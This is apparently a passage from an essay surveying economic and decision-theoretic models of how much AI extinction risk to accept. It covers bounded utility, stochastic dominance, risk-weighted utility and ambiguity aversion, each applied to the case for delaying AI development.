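Economists usually put the cap instead on how good wealth can make a single year of life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. He starts from the value US policy places on a year of an average American's life, about $250,000, or six times that person's annual consumption.

A year of life today therefore has a utility of 6, measured in years of current consumption. If the curvature is 2, consuming c times as much as today raises this utility to 7 − 1/c. This never reaches 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now.

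The next table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. In the last two rows, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Curvature 1.01 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
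| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If consumption stayed at today's level without AI, raising the utility of every year from 6 to 7 would be worth up to a one in seven, or 14 percent, risk of losing the future. But at the model's discount and death rates, ordinary growth would bring half of that improvement anyway, so the tolerable risk is half as large, or 7.1 percent.

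Utility has a cap in every column, including the first. But at a curvature of 1.01, the cap is 106, almost 18 times today's level, and people should accept a 93 percent risk of extinction for infinite wealth. In practice, the risk people should accept depends on how close they already are to the cap.

Jones finds the same pattern in a simpler model, in which each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. At a curvature of 1, where utility has no cap, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best not to start, even at a curvature of 1.

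As the last two rows of the table show, this kind of cap limits how good a year can be but not how many years people can have, so longer lives make large risks tolerable again. When Jones barely discounts the future and assumes that AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90 percent, even at a curvature of 3. One reason is that the population grows, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. But in another example with a constant number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would still justify a 50 percent risk.

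The medical argument against delay is therefore much stronger than the argument from economic growth. A cap on utility can answer the medical argument only if it limits the value of a whole life. Jones compares using AI with not using it, and notes that waiting may be best if the risk will fall.

#### When the planner accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter conclusions. Their planner wants to maximise humanity's welfare and must choose between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and AI that raises growth to 30 percent but might kill everyone at once. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. That limit falls to about one in 87,000 at a curvature of 2 and rises to 45 percent at a curvature of 1. At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

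These low limits are weak evidence for slowing AI, because they depend heavily on where utility starts. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of life at zero when consumption falls to the minimum needed to survive. Their results fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, such people have already reached 99.5 percent of the utility cap, so more wealth can hardly improve their lives. A year of life would be worth about 430 times their annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. If we use Jones's value and change nothing else, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

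That is still below the 20 percent risk in the running example, so growth alone would not justify going ahead. But a planner could accept the 4 percent risk that Barnett estimates, which would be too high under the original figure. Growiec and Prettner's main calculations also leave out medical advances, which made a large difference to Jones's results.

They also calculate how much consumption people would give up to make AI safe, using a curvature of 1, which puts no cap on utility. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up at least 10 percent even to avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction together with a 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later.

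The first figure is less absurd than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, giving up seven eighths of consumption only sets people back by about seven years. The sacrifice would be trivial after a few decades but brutal at first, when people would have to live on an eighth of what they could otherwise consume, so the figure is a poor guide to what a government should demand this year.

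#### Spending on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers a more practical estimate. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person (about $85,000).

In the basic version of the model, utility has a curvature of 2, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Giving weight to one later generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent.

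Because most of these inputs are guesses, Jones repeats the calculation ten million times with different values. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of output. It is zero in a third of the cases, mostly when the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

These results support paying for safety research more directly than they support delay. A tax that pays for research costs people money, but a delay can also lead to deaths by postponing medical advances. Still, the results show that people with bounded utility can want to make large sacrifices for safety, even if they give no weight to later generations and think the risk is only 1 percent.

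### Where to put the cap

Nobody has a good reason to cap the value of the world at 11 rather than some other number. In the example where a vast future follows success 1 percent of the time, raising the cap from 11 to 100 lowers the break-even reduction for a ten-year delay from 6.5 percentage points to 3.4. A cap of 1,000 lowers it to 0.6, and a cap of 10,000 to 0.065. Barnett's trade of a decade's delay for a one-point reduction is worth making if the cap is 600 but not if it is 500. Few people have a view on whether the future can count for 500 or 600 times as much as everyone now alive.

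A cap on the value of wealth is easier to defend, since economists can estimate from people's behaviour how quickly extra money loses importance. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of the curvature of individuals' utility are above 1. Researchers can also get some evidence about the value of extra years by asking patients which risks they would take for a longer life. But these estimates come from ordinary incomes and lifespans, so they are unreliable guides to infinite wealth or lives of 1,400 years. We have only intuitions about the total value of the world.

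### Value that already exists

If the cap applies to all the value in the universe, then how much an additional good counts depends on how much value already exists, including value from the distant past. Whether to slow AI could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant to the decision.

Suppose that past people and distant civilizations already have a value of 10.5. Saving the present generation would then reach the cap of 11, even if 680 million people died first. The deaths wouldn't affect the total value, even without a vast future, so any cut in risk, however small, would justify the delay. If the existing value were 11 or more, there would be no reason to prevent extinction.

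Kosonen gives an example in which the past also changes which gamble we should take. One option creates many happy lives if humanity's past was very good, which is likely, and the other creates a few happy lives if the past was mediocre, which is unlikely. Someone whose utility is capped may choose the second option, even though it is less likely to do any good and would do less. If the past was very good, utility is already so close to the cap that many extra lives add much less than a few would after a mediocre past.

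The cap can also give trivial harms too much weight. Kosonen imagines a coin toss in which heads creates many happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. Someone offers to create vastly more happy lives on heads, but tails would then cause a second headache. If the original number of lives already brings utility close to the cap, a person who maximises bounded utility may refuse.

A lower bound on utility causes a similar problem for bad outcomes. If there would already be a great many miserable lives, a chance of giving one more person a lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of adding an enormous number of miserable lives. This is a serious flaw in a rule for choices about AI, because some of the outcomes people fear are worse than extinction.

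### When everyone would be better off with the other option

Kosonen's most serious objection is that if we judge the world by total well-being but cap how much the total counts, we will sometimes choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

For example, suppose that two million people are in danger, and that someone places no extra value on saving more than a million. One plan has a 60 percent chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The other is certain to save a million people, chosen by a fair lottery. Each person has a 60 percent chance of survival under the first plan and a 50 percent chance under the second, so all two million would prefer the first. The person whose values are capped at a million lives would choose the second, because it is certain to reach the cap and the first has only a 60 percent chance of reaching it.

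The square-root rescuer has no cap and would make the same choice, so the conflict comes from risk aversion about totals in general. But anyone with a cap must be risk-averse at some point, and so will face cases like this one.

Some people may accept the conflict. Jones notes that many people think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although both give each person the same chance of dying. A cap on total utility can explain that preference, because losing the last of humanity reduces utility more than losing the same number of people when most would survive. But the cap also implies that we must sometimes accept a lower chance of survival for everyone to make sure that somebody survives.

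Capping the utility of each life avoids this conflict if the cap reflects how much extra years are worth to the person who lives them. We can then add up people's expected utilities without capping the sum, so an option that is better for everyone always has the higher total.

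## Stochastic dominance

Someone who maximises bounded utility has to choose the bound, and nobody has a good way to do that. Stochastic dominance avoids this problem because it needs no utility function. It only compares the options' chances of reaching each level of value.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates the idea with two tickets for a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Each ticket otherwise pays nothing.

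| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance of winning $2. The Heads ticket still turns out better if the coin lands heads. But heads and tails are equally likely, so we could move the $2 prize from tails to heads without changing the odds of winning it. The $2 ticket would then pay more than the Heads ticket on heads and the same on tails. Anyone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities should therefore prefer the Tails ticket.

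Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. Expected utility theory forbids it as long as better outcomes have higher utility. Its best-known rivals, which let people give extra weight to bad outcomes, forbid it too. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits it.

### Why dominance alone leaves the choice open

Suppose again that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent. Counting only people now alive, the chances are as follows.

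| Chance that at least this many people reach a good future | Going fast | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 billion | 80% | 81% |
| 8.2 billion | 80% | 0% |

Neither option stochastically dominates the other. Delaying gives a better chance of avoiding the worst outcome, but only going fast can produce the best one. Adding a vast future to both options doesn't change this, because the best outcome is still a vast future in which nobody died during a delay.

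Even a one-day delay that removed the entire 20 percent risk would not dominate going fast, because some people would die that day. Dominance rules out only delays that do nothing to reduce the risk. On its own, the principle seems too weak to help with decisions about AI, but it becomes much stronger once we account for value that our choice cannot affect.

### How background uncertainty creates dominance

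Tarsney imagines that Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 percent chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation, but refusing it seems reasonable because the safe option guarantees 100.

Now suppose Methuselah also owns a box that will add a random number of happy years to his life or subtract them from it. The number follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero and fairly thick tails. Half the time it lies between about −7,000 and 7,000. If his total is negative, he will live that many unhappy years instead. The table shows his chances of reaching various totals with the box.

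| Total happy years of at least | 100 years for certain | 10% chance of 1,500 years |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The gamble now gives a better chance of reaching each possible total, so it dominates. The safe option no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years, because the box might take them away. He is more likely to get 100 happy years if he gambles.

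An option with a 50 percent chance of saving two lives and a 50 percent chance of causing one death shows why this happens. Saving two lives changes whether the total value of the world reaches a given target only if the rest of the world falls short of that target by no more than two lives. Causing a death changes it only if the rest of the world meets the target with less than one life to spare. If we are very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, the first range is almost exactly twice as likely as the second, because it is twice as wide. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching any target, provided that the probabilities do not fall off too steeply anywhere.

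The background is the value that our choice cannot affect, and background uncertainty is our uncertainty about that value. People who care about the total value of the world have a lot of this uncertainty, because they don't know how many people and animals have lived, whether those lives were good, or what exists in distant galaxies.

### Tarsney's two results

An option with higher expected value will stochastically dominate the alternative if there is enough background uncertainty and the tails of the background distribution shrink no faster than exponentially. Stretching such a distribution makes neighbouring totals more nearly equal in probability, until the option with the higher expected value gives a better chance of reaching any given total.

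Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved that for any two gambles with different finite averages, some background uncertainty makes the one with the higher average dominant. They also point out that the gamble with the lower average can never become dominant. In one of their examples, a standard deviation of about $3,500 in a person's other finances is enough to make a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10 dominate doing nothing.

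Tarsney's second result limits the first. For any given background, there is a probability so small that no prize can make up for it. He illustrates this with a background that has a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, and an option with a 50 percent chance of causing one death:

- If the option also has some chance of saving two people, it has a higher expected value than doing nothing when that chance is above 25 percent. It is dominant above about 25.2 percent.
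- If it has some chance of saving 2,000 people, it has a higher expected value when that chance is above 1 in 4,000. It is dominant only above about 1 in 330.

Dominance therefore requires about the same probability as expected value in the ordinary case, but more than ten times the probability in the long shot. Raising the prize from 2,000 lives to a billion would hardly lower the probability required in the long shot, because 2,000 lives is already enough to take almost any likely background past any likely target.

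This gives Pascal a good answer to the mugger. Once the chance that the mugger is telling the truth falls below the threshold, no promise, however large, can make paying dominant, so Pascal may pay but doesn't have to.

When a person can do a certain amount of good for sure, the threshold for a long shot with an astronomical prize is approximately

sure benefit / spread of background value.

The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so we think the background is as likely to lie inside this range as outside it. For common distributions, the approximation is accurate to within about a factor of two. For someone choosing between saving 100 people for certain and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion, lowering the risk would dominate if the spread were well above 100 billion lives and survival led to a vast future.

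### A donor with $3,500

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney applies the threshold to a donor who could give $3,500 to one of the best public health programmes or spend it on reducing existential risk. Saving one life through these programmes costs roughly that much, so the sure benefit is one life and the threshold is one divided by the spread.

Tarsney estimates the spread from lives that are already over. About 100 billion humans have lived. About 10^11 mammals and at least 10^13 vertebrates are alive now, which suggests that more than 10^18 mammals and 10^21 vertebrates have lived in the past. These numbers could be wrong by large factors, and we don't know whether the average life was good or bad. In *Exceeding Expectations*, he concludes that the spread is at least around 10^9 human lives and may be far larger. He later argues for a much higher minimum, assuming that an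 average vertebrate matters at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human.

The calculation also depends on how much $3,500 reduces the risk. On a cautious estimate, the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent, a tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology, and $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the biotechnology risk. On a more optimistic estimate, $100 billion would cut the total risk by one percentage point. Tarsney also applies his minimum estimate of a 1 percent chance that survival leads to a vast future.

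| | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10^−13 | 3.5 × 10^−10 |
| Increase in the chance of a vast future | 1.4 × 10^−15 | 3.5 × 10^−12 |
| Spread needed for dominance, in human lives | 7 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^11 |

His own estimate of the spread lies between the two figures in the last row, so reducing existential risk dominates on the optimistic estimate but not on the cautious one. He still thinks a careful analysis would very likely find that it dominates, partly because he considers his estimate of the spread conservative. If he is right, a choice that looks like a textbook case of fanaticism can be justified by a principle that nearly everyone accepts.

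Tarsney does not claim that every such choice works out this way. For example, there is a tiny chance that you are carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity, and that you will pass it on unless you wear protective equipment to work and never visit a restaurant. If the future contains 10^52 lives, maximising expected value might require these precautions. Dominance almost certainly does not, because they reduce the risk by so little compared with the burden they place on you.

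### Extending the result to a pause

Tarsney's donor has an option that is certain to save a life, but going fast on AI and slowing it both have uncertain outcomes. The following extension, which is not Tarsney's, adapts his reasoning to a choice between two gambles.

As before, P is the risk of catastrophe without a delay, and Δ is the amount by which the delay cuts it. Let s be the value of the lives lost during the delay, and L the value of the future if AI goes well after the delay. If AI goes well without one, the future is worth L + s. Finally, F(y) is the probability that the background is worth y or less. Slowing AI dominates going fast if, for every y,

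Δ × [F(y + L) − F(y)] ≥ (1 − P) × [F(y) − F(y − s)],

and the left side is larger for at least one y.

The left side is the chance that the delay lifts the world above a given total by preventing a catastrophe. The right side is the chance that deaths during the delay make the world fall just short of that total. Slowing dominates if the first chance is at least as large as the second for every total.

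If the future is worth far more than the spread, and the background has thick tails, the required cut in risk, Δ, is about the number of deaths from delay, s, divided by the spread. At a 20 percent risk, Δ is about 1.1 times that ratio for a Laplace distribution and only slightly higher for a Cauchy distribution, which has much thicker tails. With 680 million deaths and a spread of 10^12 lives, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.075 percentage points.

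The table gives the required cut in percentage points for several futures, using the Laplace distribution. The second column repeats the break-even reduction for someone who maximises expected value.

| If AI goes well | Expected value | Spread of 10^10 | Spread of 10^12 | Spread of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later generations | 7.2 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Later generations worth 10 times the present one | 0.61 | 7.9 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
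| Later generations worth 1,000 times the present one | 0.0066 | 7.9 | 0.075 | 0.0070 |
| 10^16 future lives | 0.0000054 | 7.9 | 0.075 | 0.00075 |

When the future is small compared with the spread, a delay needs to cut the risk by almost exactly the same amount to be dominant as it does to be favored by expected value. This makes the moderate-future argument much harder to resist. If later generations are worth ten times the present one and the spread is 10^12, a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point is dominant. Someone who shares those assumptions cannot justify rejecting the delay by appealing to risk aversion or a refusal to gamble on small probabilities.

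Once the number of future lives at stake exceeds the spread, increasing it further hardly changes the cut in risk that dominance requires. With 10^16 future lives at stake and a spread of 10^12, dominance requires a cut more than 10,000 times as large as expected value does, and it doesn't settle the choice when the cut falls between those two thresholds. Dominance therefore supports the enormous-future argument when a slowdown noticeably reduces the risk, but not the version that relies on a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point.

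Whether a delay is dominant, however, depends on the spread of our uncertainty about everything else. If the spread is near 10^9 lives, Tarsney's earlier minimum, a ten-year delay can't dominate even if it makes AI perfectly safe, because too many people die during the delay relative to the spread. A ten-year delay can dominate by cutting a 20 percent risk only if the spread is at least about 4 billion lives. But a 14-day wait loses only about 2.6 million lives, so with a vast future at stake, it is dominant at a spread of 10^9 if it cuts the risk by about 0.3 percentage points.

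These figures treat every death during the delay as the loss of one ordinary life. If AI would have let each person live another 1,400 years, each death might count as the loss of about 20 ordinary lives. The cut needed at a spread of 10^12 would then rise from 0.075 to about 1.5 points. Critics of delay who expect AI to extend life enormously can resist the argument more easily, though not if the spread is 10^14.

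### When a vast future is unlikely even after success

The table assumes that the future it describes always follows if AI goes well. The next table keeps the spread at 10^12 but assumes that a vast future follows only some of the time, and that otherwise nobody comes after the present generation.

| Chance of a vast future if AI goes well | Cut needed for dominance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
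| 100% | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.6 |
| 0% | 7.3 |

At Tarsney's minimum estimate of 1 percent, a delay that cuts the risk by ten points is still dominant. A delay with the one-point cut that Barnett rejects is not, because the cut doesn't outweigh the deaths during the delay at every possible total. If the spread were 10^14, the cut required for dominance would fall to about 0.07 points, and both delays would be dominant.

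When slowing AI doesn't stochastically dominate going fast, going fast usually doesn't dominate slowing either. If slowing has the higher expected value, no amount of background uncertainty can make going fast dominant. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of a vast future can therefore rationally accept or refuse a decade of delay in exchange for a one-percentage-point cut in risk.

Stochastic dominance doesn't inherently favour caution. If survival would lead to no later generations, it supports Barnett. Going fast then has the higher expected value, and with a spread of 10^12 it dominates any ten-year delay that cuts the risk by less than about 7.2 percentage points.

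### Whether the assumptions hold

#### Adding up value impartially

The argument assumes that we should judge the world by its total value and count every life equally, wherever and whenever it occurs. People who accept this can still disagree about risk. Someone whose utility approaches a cap as total value grows still has to choose a dominant option, because more value always gives them slightly more utility.

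A cap on the value of later generations changes which outcomes count as better, rather than how much risk we should take to reach them. Someone who accepts such a cap must replace the vast future with a smaller one before applying the test. If the cap is ten times the value of the present generation, the delay needs a cut of 0.65 points at a spread of 10^12, only slightly more than expected value requires.

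Tarsney also extends the argument to people who care about promises, friendship or their own projects as well as total value. If they give total value any significant weight, their uncertainty about it is likely to be much larger than the other considerations in most choices.

#### Counting animals

The case for a spread of 10^12 rests mostly on animals. If 10^21 vertebrates have lived and each counts for a ten-thousandth of a human, together they count for as much as 10^17 humans. Being unsure about even a hundred-thousandth of that total gives a spread of around 10^12.

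Someone who counts only humans has far less uncertainty. If they are confident that past human lives were good on average and unsure only how many there were, the spread might be a few billion, which is too little to help the case for a ten-year delay. If they have no idea whether the average life was good or bad, the spread could approach 10^11. The required cut would then be about 0.76 points, assuming success is certain to lead to a vast future. Distant civilizations could make the spread larger, but nobody knows whether any exist.

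#### Thick tails

The number of lives on Earth so far is finite, so uncertainty about the past can provide a wide spread but not thick tails. Tarsney gets the tails mainly from uncertainty about the size of the universe. Astronomers have found no upper limit on its size, and one reasonable way of assigning probabilities to possible sizes produces very thick tails. He adds that if we give any credence to a distribution with thick tails, the average of the distributions we consider plausible will have thick tails too.

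The thickness of both tails matters. *Exceeding Expectations* mostly discusses symmetrical backgrounds, but *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) shows that a thick tail on the bad side alone does not guarantee dominance when both options are risky, as they are with AI. When the argument is extended to a pause, the tail on the good side matters most, because deaths during a delay are most likely to change the result there.

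Thin tails would weaken the case for delay less than this suggests. Suppose the background followed a normal distribution with a spread of 10^12 lives, and a vast future always followed success. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would no longer dominate. But it would lower the chance of reaching a given total only for totals with less than a one in 10^41 chance of being reached. Someone who refused the delay for that reason would be letting an extremely small probability decide, which is what critics of fanaticism want to avoid.

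An infinite universe poses a harder problem, because adding lives to an infinite total does not increase it in any ordinary sense. Tarsney says little about this case but notes that expected value reasoning handles it no better.

#### Independence

The background must be independent of which option we choose and of how that option turns out. The value of past lives meets the first condition, since nothing we do about AI can change it. It may not meet the second, because someone who suspects that most conscious lives contain more suffering than happiness should expect less of both the past and the future. For that person, learning that the background was bad would be evidence that survival was worth less. The value of civilizations elsewhere may also fail the second condition, because if they are common, advanced technology may be easier to survive than we fear.

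Links like these mean that the inequality for a pause no longer applies as it stands, though they do not refute the argument. To adjust the inequality, we would need to know how the value of the future varies with the value of the background, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Whether lives we cannot affect should matter

Many people will find it strange that uncertainty about dinosaurs or distant aliens could affect whether we should slow AI. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen calls the principle that such uncertainty is irrelevant "Simple Separability". It resembles the idea behind Wilkinson's example of the ancient Egyptians.

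Someone who maximises expected value has no such problem, because the background adds the same amount to the expected value of every option. The background makes a difference only to people who are averse to risk or unwilling to act on small probabilities. If they judge the world as a whole, they should also consider the risk to the world as a whole, and a gamble that looks dangerous in isolation may barely affect that risk. Similarly, an investor might judge a risky share by its effect on an entire portfolio.

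Methuselah's box makes this persuasive, since all the years in the box are his own. Tarsney argues that a utilitarian should think about other people's lives in the same way, because a utilitarian doesn't care who enjoys a good life or when. That seems right for utilitarians, but the comparison is much less persuasive for someone who cares about saving particular people. For example, being unsure how many fish lived in the Jurassic gives a doctor who wants her patients to survive no reason to feel safer about a risky treatment.

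A critic of delay could take the doctor's view of the 680 million people who would die waiting. But the critic would then need a reason to reject the gamble beyond calling it irrational, such as a duty to those people or a special aversion to causing deaths.

### People who count only the present generation

The result is of almost no help to someone who counts only people now alive. Tarsney argues that even people who care only about their village, their country or the present generation are often uncertain enough for dominance to guide their ordinary choices. They don't know how most of their neighbours' lives will go, and a typical decision affects only a small part of what they care about.

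Unlike an ordinary choice, slowing AI affects almost everything such a person cares about. An AI catastrophe would end all 8.2 billion lives, so the only part of those lives that can count as background, unaffected by the choice, is the years people have already lived.

The uncertainty about those years is too small for dominance. For a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, dominance requires a spread of about 17 billion lives. That is more than twice the number of people alive, who on average have about half of their lives left. Dominance therefore cannot settle this person's choice between an 80 percent chance that 8.2 billion people reach a good future and a 90 percent chance that about 7.5 billion do. The delay saves more people in expectation, but whether that is a good enough reason to choose it depends on this person's attitude to risk.

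## Risk aversion, precaution and consent

Someone who counts only people alive now still has to decide how much risk to accept on their behalf. One way to be cautious is to count each extra life for less as the total grows, as bounded utility does. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed another, called risk-weighted expected utility, in which a cautious person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, and good outcomes less.

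### Extra weight on the worst outcomes

Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, with utilities u1, u2 and u3 from worst to best and probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u1 + R(p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + R(p3) × (u3 − u2).

The person is sure to get at least u1. They have a p2 + p3 chance of getting at least u2, and the function R turns that chance into a weight. R rises from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p^1.5, a 50 percent chance has a weight of only 0.35, so this person would rather save 36 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 100. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, calls this moderate risk aversion.

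In the running example, going fast is worth R(0.8) × (1 + M), where M is the value of later generations. A ten-year delay is worth R(0.8 + Δ) × (0.917 + M). The table shows the break-even reduction in percentage points.

| Attitude to risk | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, R(p) = p | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Moderately averse, R(p) = p^1.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| More averse, R(p) = p^2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.30 |

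Risk aversion makes a delay easier to justify because a delay, like insurance, gives up part of the best outcome to make the worst one less likely. The effect is modest. A moderately risk-averse person would accept Barnett's trade of a decade's delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk once M reaches about 3.5, compared with 5.7 for a risk-neutral person.

Risk weighting doesn't get rid of fanaticism either. If R(p) = p^1.5, a one in a billion billion chance has a weight of 10^−27. When that is a chance of 10^52 lives, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is still worth about 10^23 lives, far more than the 680 million lost in a ten-year delay.

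### Futures worse than extinction

These calculations assume that extinction is the worst thing that can happen. Pettigrew adds the possibility that humanity survives in misery. In his model, there is a one in 100,000 chance that ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years, and a one in ten million chance that as many people suffer terribly for as long. There is a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century, and otherwise the future is middling. A donor can give to a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, or to one that raises it by the same amount by working toward a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

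Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, preventing extinction has the higher expected value. But if R(p) = p^1.5, the miserable future has a weight of about 1.5 in ten million and the happy future about 0.3 in ten million. A moderately risk-averse donor should therefore pay to hasten extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the moral assumptions, and he takes no side on whether they are right.

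The result holds for a wide range of extinction risks. It reverses at this level of risk aversion if the happy future is between two and three times as good as the miserable one is bad. The happy future might be that good if art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give.

It also depends on how unlikely Pettigrew assumes the happy future is, because his weighting shrinks small chances of good outcomes the most. Suppose that slowing AI raises the chances of a vast happy future and an equally vast miserable one in the same proportion, and that both are so large that the present generation hardly matters. If the happy future has a 0.8 percent chance, a person with R(p) = p^1.5 stops wanting humanity to survive once the miserable future is about an eleventh as likely as the happy one. But if survival always leads to one or the other, they want humanity to survive unless the chance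 that survival leads to misery is at least about 45 percent. People who expect AI to go very well if it doesn't kill us can therefore be risk-averse without any reason to welcome extinction.

Slowing AI might also directly change the odds of a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that turning a miserable future into a good one is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They favour working on threats such as permanent totalitarianism. They add that humanity could end peacefully only if nearly everyone stopped having children, so people who tried to hasten extinction might cause wars and make a miserable future more likely.

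For a risk-averse person, a lot depends on what the extra time is for. Safety research that prevents both extinction and a cruel AI-run dictatorship looks better to them than to someone who is risk-neutral, while a pause that prevents extinction but relies on a worldwide surveillance state could look much worse.

### Aversion to making no difference

People often say they are too risk-averse to give money to reduce extinction risk, because the money will almost certainly achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) object that these people are averse to risk in the difference they make. Someone averse to risk in how well the world goes might give more to prevent disasters.

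Risk aversion about the state of the world and risk aversion about the difference one makes can lead to opposite verdicts on the same delay. Suppose a government takes going fast as its baseline, counts only people alive now, and considers a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that the delay loses 680 million lives, a 10 percent chance that it saves about 7.5 billion, and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies anyway. If the government weights risk by R(p) = p^1.5 and applies this to the state of the world, it accepts the delay, because it needs a cut of only 4.8 points. If it applies the same weights to the difference it makes, it rejects the delay, because it gives so much weight to the chance of making things worse that it would need a cut of about 19 points, nearly the whole risk.

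The same attitude discourages people from campaigning for a pause, even if they want their government to adopt one, because a single campaigner will almost certainly make no difference.

Greaves and colleagues think this attitude conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In a version of one of their examples, other people will save ten lives if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. You can either save ten more people however it lands, or save nobody on heads and 21 people on tails. In total, 20 people are saved on heads and 10 on tails if you choose the first option, and 10 on heads and 21 on tails if you choose the second.

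| Your choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Save ten people for certain | 20 | 10 |
| Save 21 people on tails only | 10 | 21 |

The second row stochastically dominates the first, because it offers the same chance of saving at least 20 people and a better chance of saving 21. But a person who hates the thought of saving nobody may choose the first.

Groups can also do worse when each member wants to be sure of having helped. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people who each choose between saving two lives for certain, while causing some minor harm, and backing a risky project that saves either four people or nobody. Exactly one of the two projects will succeed. If both people play safe, they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm. A safety movement whose members all avoided research that might lead nowhere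 could fail in the same way.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, and they suggest that it may reflect a wish for a meaningful life. That wish seems reasonable in someone choosing a career, but it is a poor reason for a government to reject a policy that would make its citizens safer.

### Ambiguity and the worst case

The risk discussed so far has had a known probability. Many people are also averse to ambiguity, meaning they dislike relying on probabilities they don't know. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins.

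In one model of this attitude, a person calculates the expected value of an option under every probability they consider reasonable, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. Someone more averse to ambiguity gives more weight to the lowest. Suppose reasonable estimates of the risk from AI range from 4 to 75 percent, and a ten-year delay would halve the risk, whatever it is. The table shows the share of people now alive who can expect to reach a good future.

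| | If the risk is 4% | If the risk is 75% | Equal weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going fast | 96% | 25% | 60% |
| Ten-year delay | 90% | 57% | 74% |

A person would prefer going fast only if they gave the optimistic estimate more than about 84 percent of the weight. But if another reasonable estimate is that the delay would backfire and raise a 75 percent risk to 80 percent, the delay's worst case falls to 18 percent, below the 25 percent for going fast, and someone who considers only the worst estimate should go fast. Aversion to ambiguity therefore supports a delay only if the delay improves the worst reasonable estimate, which people who distrust all the numbers will find hard to establish.

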